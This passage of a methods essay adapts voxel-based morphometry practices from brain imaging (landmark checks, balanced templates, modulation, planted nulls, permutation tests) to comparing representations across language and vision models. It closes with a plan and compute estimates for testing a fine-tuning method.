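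A calibrated score near zero is just as hard to interpret. The models may be unrelated, the captions may be too noisy, or a single extreme input may dominate the measure. A single score also cannot show where the models differ. In VBM, every voxel above the threshold marks where the groups differ, whereas a layer pair above the threshold marks where two models are alike. A layer pair below the threshold does not establish a difference. Testing whether two kinds of training produce different networks would require shuffling the training conditions instead of the inputs.

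## Which VBM corrections carry over to model comparison

Most of the eight practices that protect VBM studies against false findings carry over to networks, and some work better there because researchers can copy, retrain and deliberately alter a network. Modulation needs a different formula, and smoothing doesn't work in its usual form. Another of the eight practices is comparing groups. Shuffling the training conditions only works if researchers have trained several networks under each condition, just as a VBM study needs several people in each group.

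### Landmarks the match has not used

Ashburner and Friston accept that systematic registration errors can produce VBM findings, so careful researchers check the registration before interpreting the map. Pereira and colleagues did this with 20 anatomical points marked by hand. The check was fair because the program had not used those points to compute the warp.

For networks, the simplest landmarks are inputs not used to fit the match. Without them, even a rotation can seem to match two networks far better than it does. If the networks have unrelated random activations, and there are as many inputs as units, the best rotation gives a cosine similarity of about 0.75 on the inputs used to fit it and about zero on new ones. With far fewer inputs than units, the similarity on the fitted inputs approaches 1. This is because the activation vectors for different inputs are then almost at right angles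 to one another, and a rotation can carry any such set almost exactly onto any other.

Saha and colleagues tested their shared space on new inputs for language models as well as vision networks. They aligned 12 language models and tried to find the matching item among 300 new ones. The success rate was 97 percent for Llama 3 8B but 55 percent for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, compared with 0.3 percent for guessing. An apparent peculiarity in the Qwen model therefore deserves more suspicion than one in the Llama model.

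A good result on new inputs does not guarantee that a particular concept is in the right place. For that, a researcher can choose a few concepts that both networks certainly have, such as whether a text is in French. In each network, the concept's direction is the average activation on French text minus the average on other text. If the directions are $v$ and $v'$, and $Q$ is the fitted rotation, the landmark error is the angle

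$$\theta = \arccos\frac{(vQ)\cdot v'}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert v'\rVert}.$$

If the directions for familiar concepts typically differ by 8 degrees between the two networks, a 6-degree shift in another concept is not evidence that training changed it. Part of the angle comes from estimating the directions on limited text. Comparing estimates from two halves of the text in the same network shows how large that part is. Jiralerspong and Bricken's test of exclusive latents is related to this check, since they transferred directions between models and compared the effects on behaviour.

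### A template that favours neither group

DARTEL builds a template by averaging the brain scans in the study. Lambert and colleagues say this makes the findings depend less on the choice of template. The average can still favour one group if the groups are unbalanced. In the FSL course, the Oxford imaging centre FMRIB tells students to balance the groups when they build the template, but not in the test that follows.

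As in VBM, a template averaged from groups of unequal size can bias a comparison of networks. Suppose that, after rotation, all control networks have one representation and all specially trained networks have another, at a distance $\delta$ from it. A template averaged from eight controls and two trained networks lies $0.2\delta$ from the controls and $0.8\delta$ from the trained networks, so the trained networks look four times as unusual as the controls. A template averaged from five of each lies $0.5\delta$ from both groups.

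Two studies from 2026 built group templates for networks. The procedure of Saha and colleagues, which adds columns of zeros to the smaller representations, may stop at a local optimum, so it is worth repeating from other starting points. After building the template, they measured how closely the networks agreed on each input. Different sets of vision networks, such as convolutional networks and transformers, tended to agree on the same images, usually typical examples of their category. Agreement scores from untrained networks were largely unrelated to those from trained networks, so the pattern of agreement comes from training.

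In *Modulating cross-modal convergence with single-stimulus, intra-modal dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) aligned four vision transformers on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and measured how far each model's representation of a picture lay from the template. On the pictures where the vision models agreed most, their similarity to language models was up to twice as high as on those where they agreed least.

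They also left out each model in turn and built the template from the other three. The more those three disagreed on a picture, the further the fourth tended to be from the template, but the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.43. They fitted and scored the rotations on the same pictures, with up to 1,536 columns for 1,024 pictures, so the distances are probably smaller than they would be on new pictures. This matters less for ranking pictures than for judging how similar the models are.

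Comparing just two models can also favour one of them. Lambert and colleagues describe this bias in studies that follow people over time. If the program warps every later scan onto the first, every scan except the first has interpolation errors. Applying a base model's dictionary to the fine-tuned version creates a similar imbalance, because the dictionary was trained only on the base model.

One remedy is to train a dictionary on each model and apply it to the other model. If the error rises equally in both directions, the likely cause is a general drift in coordinates. If the base model's dictionary does much worse on the fine-tuned model than the fine-tuned model's dictionary does on the base model, the fine-tuned model may contain something the base model lacks.

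### What the map stretched

Modulation restores the volume that a warp has changed. For networks, the matching step is to report how much the alignment map stretched or shrank each direction. Any linear map $W$ breaks down into a rotation, a set of separate stretches and another rotation:

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the stretch factors. VBM uses their product, which is the absolute value of the determinant, but for networks this product can hide stretches that cancel out. In the earlier example, network A has the activations $(3a, b)$ and network B has $(a, 3b)$. The map from A to B fits perfectly, with stretch factors of 1/3 and 3. Their product is 1, the same as if nothing had changed size, so researchers should report the factors individually.

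Noise makes fitted scale factors too small. Suppose a feature varies twice as much in network B as in network A, and its values in the two networks correlate at 0.8. Regressing B on A gives a factor of $0.8\times2=1.6$, and regressing A on B gives $0.8\times0.5=0.4$. The square root of their ratio, $\sqrt{1.6/0.4}=2$, recovers the relative scale, and their product, 0.64, is the squared correlation. Fitting the map in both directions therefore separates a real difference in scale from a poor match.

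Hosseini and colleagues align representations using only rotations and reflections, because they argue that a general linear map can absorb differences in scale and change how activations vary together. They separately scale every representation to the same total size. Any remaining stretch of one representation relative to the other counts towards the mismatch. For networks A and B, the best rotation leaves a difference with 80 percent as much variance as either network, even though both contain the same two features. Latent scaling offers a similar comparison for single concepts.

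VBM evidence suggests keeping the stretch factors separate from the main comparison. Radua, Canales-Rodríguez and colleagues (2014), in *Validity of modulation and optimal settings for advanced voxel-based morphometry*, added small artificial abnormalities, mainly thinner cortex, to scans of healthy people. Modulation substantially reduced the chance of detecting them because it made the measurements more variable. This reduction was greater with high-resolution registration.

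Suppose tissue values vary by 8 percent between people and volume factors vary independently by 10 percent. Their product then varies by about $\sqrt{8^2+10^2}\approx12.8$ percent. If the warp leaves the thinning in the tissue map, a modulated study needs roughly 2.6 times as many people as an unmodulated one to detect it.

Radua and colleagues recommend unmodulated data for detecting thinning, whereas Lambert and colleagues include modulation in their standard procedure and warn that unmodulated results are harder to interpret. Both positions are reasonable, since the first is about sensitivity and the second about interpretation. Researchers comparing networks can avoid the choice by reporting both how well the representations match after alignment and how much the alignment stretched them, much as other researchers report cortical area and thickness separately.

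### Why smoothing fails across units

Smoothing works in VBM because neighbouring voxels hold neighbouring tissue, but the units in most network layers have no such order and can be listed in any sequence without changing the network. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the average activity of four units by +1, −1, +1 and −1. Averaging neighbouring pairs gives 0 and 0, which hides the change. If the same units are listed so that the changes are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the averages are +1 and −1.

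Averaging over inputs has no such problem. If $K$ is a matrix that averages groups of rows, then

$$(KR)Q = K(RQ),$$

so the result does not depend on whether the researcher rotates the representation before or after averaging. For example, one can average the activations over twenty French news articles instead of comparing them article by article. This reduces noise, but it also hides any change that affects only a few of the articles. Researchers should choose the groups before looking at the results, because they could otherwise pick whichever grouping produces a difference.

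Some networks do have real neighbourhoods. Each unit in a convolutional network has a position in the image, so averaging over nearby positions makes sense. With sparse autoencoders, researchers can pool latents that point in similar directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents covered nearly the same part of the activation space under different seeds, so the group may be more reliable than individual latents.

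The width of the average should suit the expected effect, as in VBM. Radua and colleagues got their best results with large smoothing kernels, but Lambert and colleagues note that very small structures deep in the brain may need kernels well below 4 millimetres.

### Planted differences and planted nulls

Radua and colleagues could measure sensitivity because they knew where the planted abnormalities were. In each of ten comparisons between 32 altered and 32 unaltered images, they measured how much of the planted abnormality each method detected and how often it reported something else. The altered and unaltered images came from different people, so the methods had to detect the abnormality among ordinary differences between brains.

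*Delta-Crosscoder* used planted changes in ten language models. A design closer to Radua's would plant the change in several training runs and compare them with other runs, not with copies of themselves. A method that finds a planted false fact when nothing else differs may miss it among the usual differences between runs. Planting the change at several strengths would also show the smallest change a method can detect.

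In *False positives in neuroimaging genetics using voxel-based morphometry data*, Silver, Montana and Nichols (2011) tested grey matter volume against 700 gene variants that they had selected as having no effect, so they could count any association that passed the threshold as a false positive.

Researchers can run an even cleaner test on networks by rotating a model's residual stream and adjusting the weights to match, which leaves every output unchanged. If a method finds a difference between the original and rotated models, that difference comes from the choice of coordinates. The test requires no training, and no similar test exists for brains.

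It does not include the natural variation between training runs, though. To measure that variation, researchers can train two sets of models identically except for their random seeds, then compare the sets as if they came from different conditions. If a method finds 30 changed latents on average in these comparisons and 40 in the real one, about three quarters of the 40 are probably false.

Results from tests with planted changes may not generalise to other kinds of change. The settings that Radua and colleagues recommend suit thin cortex but may not suit an unusual fold. Similarly, a method that reliably finds a planted fact may still miss a change in how a model reasons.

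### One model against one other

Clinicians often want to know whether a particular patient's brain is abnormal. Scarpazza, Sartori and colleagues (2013), in *When the single matters more than the group*, tested how well VBM can be used to determine this. They took 200 young adults without any neurological or psychiatric diagnosis and compared each with 16 others of similar age and the same sex. At the usual threshold, about 5 percent should have shown a false increase in grey matter somewhere, and about 5 percent a false decrease.

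At least one increase in grey matter appeared in 93.5 percent of people, and at least one decrease in 71 percent. The average person had seven or eight regions with apparently too much grey matter. Even at a threshold fifty times stricter, 49 percent still showed an increase. Wider smoothing reduced the false increases but produced more false decreases.

The cause is a statistical test that assumes normally distributed data. Departures from normality matter little when the test compares two groups of equal size, but when it compares a single person with a group, that person has no group average to even them out. *Voxel-based magnetic resonance image postprocessing in epilepsy* reports a similar problem. Its analysis wrongly flagged 34 percent of healthy controls on grey matter volume, and between 10 and 68 percent depending on the type of map.

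Adding people to the smaller group gradually lowers the false positive rate. *Restoring statistical validity in group analyses of motion-corrupted MRI data* reports false positives in 86 percent of grey matter comparisons when the smaller group had two images. The rate was 51 percent with five images, 20 percent with ten and 5 percent with sixty.

A permutation test can also control the error rate for a single person. In *When the Single Matters more than the Group (II)*, Scarpazza, Nichols and colleagues (2016) compared healthy individuals, one at a time, with 100 controls. They treated each of the 101 people in turn as the patient, then checked how extreme the result was for the person actually being tested. The rate of false findings was mostly near 5 percent and never exceeded 8 percent. An ordinary test in the same study found false increases in about half of the people.

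Lambert and colleagues still advised against permutation tests for single cases in 2020, but these earlier results are a good reason to disagree if the control group is large. With only 16 controls, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/17, or about 0.06, so no finding could pass the usual 0.05 threshold. Even a valid result shows only that a person is unusual, which can also be true of healthy people.

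Comparisons of language models often have one model on each side, such as a base model and its chat version. That is enough for a question about those two models, as in a safety check before release, but not to conclude that a training method causes a certain change, because another run of the same method might have turned out differently. The measuring tool also introduces chance variation, as shown by Jiralerspong and Bricken's latent for American exceptionalism, which appeared in two of three crosscoder runs.

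Testing more inputs does not replace testing more runs. Suppose that a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of $s_r$ and between inputs with a standard deviation of $s_x$. With $n$ runs per condition and $m$ separate inputs for each run, the variance of the difference between the two conditions is

$$\frac{2}{n}\left(s_r^2+\frac{s_x^2}{m}\right).$$

Adding inputs shrinks only the last term. If $s_r$ is 0.03, $s_x$ is 1 and each condition has one run with 10,000 inputs, the true standard error is about 0.045, but considering only the inputs would give 0.014. A difference of 0.045 would then look highly significant, although training the same model twice could easily produce it.

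For the same reason, several dictionaries trained on one model do not count as several models, just as repeated scans of one person measure how reliable the scanner is but not how much people vary.

### A second pipeline

*Choice of Voxel-based Morphometry processing pipeline drives variability* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares four VBM pipelines, each run on the same scans at its recommended settings. It tests for sex differences in 200 young adults and for effects of age in 494 people aged 19 to 80. For each result, the table shows the percentage of voxels that each pipeline marked as significant, out of all the voxels marked by at least one pipeline.

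| Pipeline | More in men | More in women | Loss with age | Gain with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 74 | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| FSLVBM | 39 | 21 | 21 | 96 |
| FSLANAT | 25 | 92 | 0.1 | 0 |
| In-house pipeline based on sMRIPrep | 0 | 0 | 77 | 7 |

A researcher using CAT would report that men have more grey matter than women in many regions and less in none. With FSLANAT, the main finding would be that women have more in the parietal lobes. Three of the four pipelines agreed on 11 percent of the voxels where men seemed to have more, and the fourth showed no sex difference.

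The threshold does not explain the disagreement, because correlations between the four unthresholded maps of sex differences ranged from about zero to 0.63. Using one template for all the pipelines hardly improved agreement. Removing scans that looked unlike the rest brought the results somewhat closer, but each pipeline excluded different scans.

Modulation may contribute to the disagreement, since CAT's recommended setting preserves differences in overall head size and FSL's does not. But the disagreement remained when Zhou and colleagues also standardised the calculation of head size.

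All four pipelines still preserved real information. A program trained on the output of any one of them could predict age with a correlation above 0.8 and sex with 68 to 94 percent accuracy. The pipelines agreed much more on whether the groups differed than on where in the brain they differed. The same may be true of network comparisons. Several methods could correctly find that two kinds of training produce different models, but attribute the difference to different latents.

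Gröger and colleagues found that calibration removed most of the trend with model size on CKA but almost none of it on neighbour overlap, so the choice of measure matters a great deal. A comparison of models should therefore use at least two methods that share few steps, such as a crosscoder and a measure that needs no dictionary. Agreement between them does not prove that they are right, as Zhou and colleagues point out for VBM, where nobody knows the true answer.

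Trying several methods also creates more chances for a false finding. Three kinds of alignment, three dictionaries, four layers and two collections of text give 72 possible analyses. If there were no real effect, three or four of these would still pass a 5 percent significance threshold on average. Researchers should therefore name one main analysis in advance and report the rest as checks.

VBM researchers have had a list of ten reporting rules since 2008. The rules mainly require a paper to describe every processing step and decision clearly enough for others to repeat the study, and to justify unusual methods and settings. For networks, this would include the exact model versions, random seeds, layer and word positions, any rescaling, the type of map and its fit on new inputs, the dictionary settings, and the number of analyses tried.

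### Checkpoints of one run

Following the same people over time removes most of the differences between individuals and makes registration easier. In the procedure that Lambert and colleagues teach, SPM12 averages each person's scans and measures each scan's change in volume from that average, so no single scan serves as the reference. Researchers then calculate each person's rate of change and compare these rates between groups. Ziegler, Penny and colleagues (2015) developed a more elaborate statistical framework that models how each brain changes over time.

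Training runs suit this approach because researchers can save as many checkpoints as they like. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* follows concepts across checkpoints. The coordinates still need matching over long periods, as McCann's early and final snapshots of Pythia show. Following the SPM12 procedure, one would rotate all the checkpoints of a run to their common average, calculate how fast a feature grows, and treat that rate as one data point, however many checkpoints the run has.

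Unlike a person, a network can also be copied, so researchers can train one copy of a checkpoint with a new method and another without it. Because the copies start out identical, no earlier differences affect the comparison. But the conclusion applies only to that starting model, much as a treatment tested on clones of one person might work differently in someone else.

### A plan for testing a fine-tuning method

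To test whether a new fine-tuning method changes a model's representation more than ordinary fine-tuning does, a laboratory should compare it with control models that receive the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts. Without these controls, the test would count the effects of any further training as effects of the new method. Similarly, the first group in Broessner and colleagues' study seemed to show an effect of pain until the researchers scanned people who had received no shocks.

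1. Before training, choose one layer, one collection of inputs and one main score. A suitable score is the distance of run $i$ from the base model after the best rotation:

$$y_i = \frac{\lVert R_iQ_i-R_0\rVert_F}{\lVert R_0\rVert_F}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the base model's representation and $R_i$ is the fine-tuned model's. The base model can serve as the template because both groups start from it.

2. Train five models with the new method and five with ordinary fine-tuning. Give each run its own random seed and its own order of training examples.

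3. Fit each rotation $Q_i$ on half of the inputs and calculate $y_i$ on the other half. Check the landmark concepts, and report the stretch factors of an unrestricted linear map alongside the main score.

4. Subtract the controls' average score from the average for the new method. Then assign the ten models to two groups of five in every possible way and calculate the difference each time. The $p$-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

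5. Run the same analysis on five models with a planted change, and on rotated copies of the existing models, to measure what the method misses and what it invents.

6. Repeat the main analysis with a different kind of measure, such as the overlap of nearest neighbours, and publish all the choices and results.

The number of runs limits how strong the evidence can be.

| Runs per condition | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided $p$ | Smallest $p$ without a direction |
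|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The last column applies to scores that only measure how far apart the two groups are. Swapping the groups' names leaves such a score unchanged, so at least two assignments tie for the largest value. With three runs per condition, a study using such a score could never reach a p-value of 0.05.

Even in a one-sided test, three runs per group can reach $p = 0.05$ only if the two groups' scores don't overlap. Suppose that the new method gives distances of 0.28, 0.31 and 0.35, and the controls give 0.22, 0.24 and 0.25. The real assignment of runs to groups gives the largest difference of the 20 possible assignments, so $p$ is 0.05. If the control that scored 0.24 had scored 0.29 instead, one other assignment would give a larger difference, and $p$ would be 0.10.

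If the new method shifts the score by two standard deviations and the scores follow a bell curve, three runs per condition would detect the shift about 62 percent of the time, and five would detect it nearly 90 percent of the time.

The shuffling of group labels must also match how the researchers trained and analysed the models. If each treated run shares its seed and data order with one control, only swaps within these pairs are valid. Five pairs give 32 possible assignments, so the smallest possible one-sided $p$ is about 0.03. If the analysis uses the group labels, for instance to train a crosscoder on treated and control models, the researchers must repeat that step for every assignment. Alignment to the base model does not use the labels, so they need to do it only once.

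A laboratory that tests many latents can use VBM's correction for multiple comparisons, which records the largest difference across all latents for each assignment of runs to conditions. With five runs per condition, there are 252 possible assignments, and the largest difference under the real assignment must rank among the top 12 to be significant at the 5% level.

The full plan takes 15 training runs, of which five use the new method, five are controls and five include a planted change. Training is commonly estimated to take six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes about $4.8\times10^{18}$ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take a little over three hours per run, or about 50 hours for all 15. With 70 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, one run would take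 about 2,900 hours on the same chip and the whole plan about 44,000. Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model also has to generate text during training. Recording the activations takes little compute compared with training.

For large models, one can save compute by running the full plan on a small model from the same family and then training four large ones, one with the new method and three controls. *Early neuroimaging markers of FOXP2 intragenic deletion* describes a useful precaution for single cases, comparing each control with the remaining controls as well. Here, this would show how much an ordinary run differs from the others when it takes the place of the treated model. With four models, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.25, so the result would be descriptive rather than a statistical test.

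Starting all the runs of one condition from a shared, partly trained model would save more computing time but remove the variation that arises early in fine-tuning. The runs would look too much alike, and a chance difference between the two conditions' starting points could look like an effect of the method. Sharing the early training is safe only if both conditions start from the same checkpoint and the new method is introduced after it.

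The cheaper version also assumes that the method affects large and small models in the same way. Repeating the full plan at two small sizes would give some idea of whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size before the laboratory pays for the large runs.
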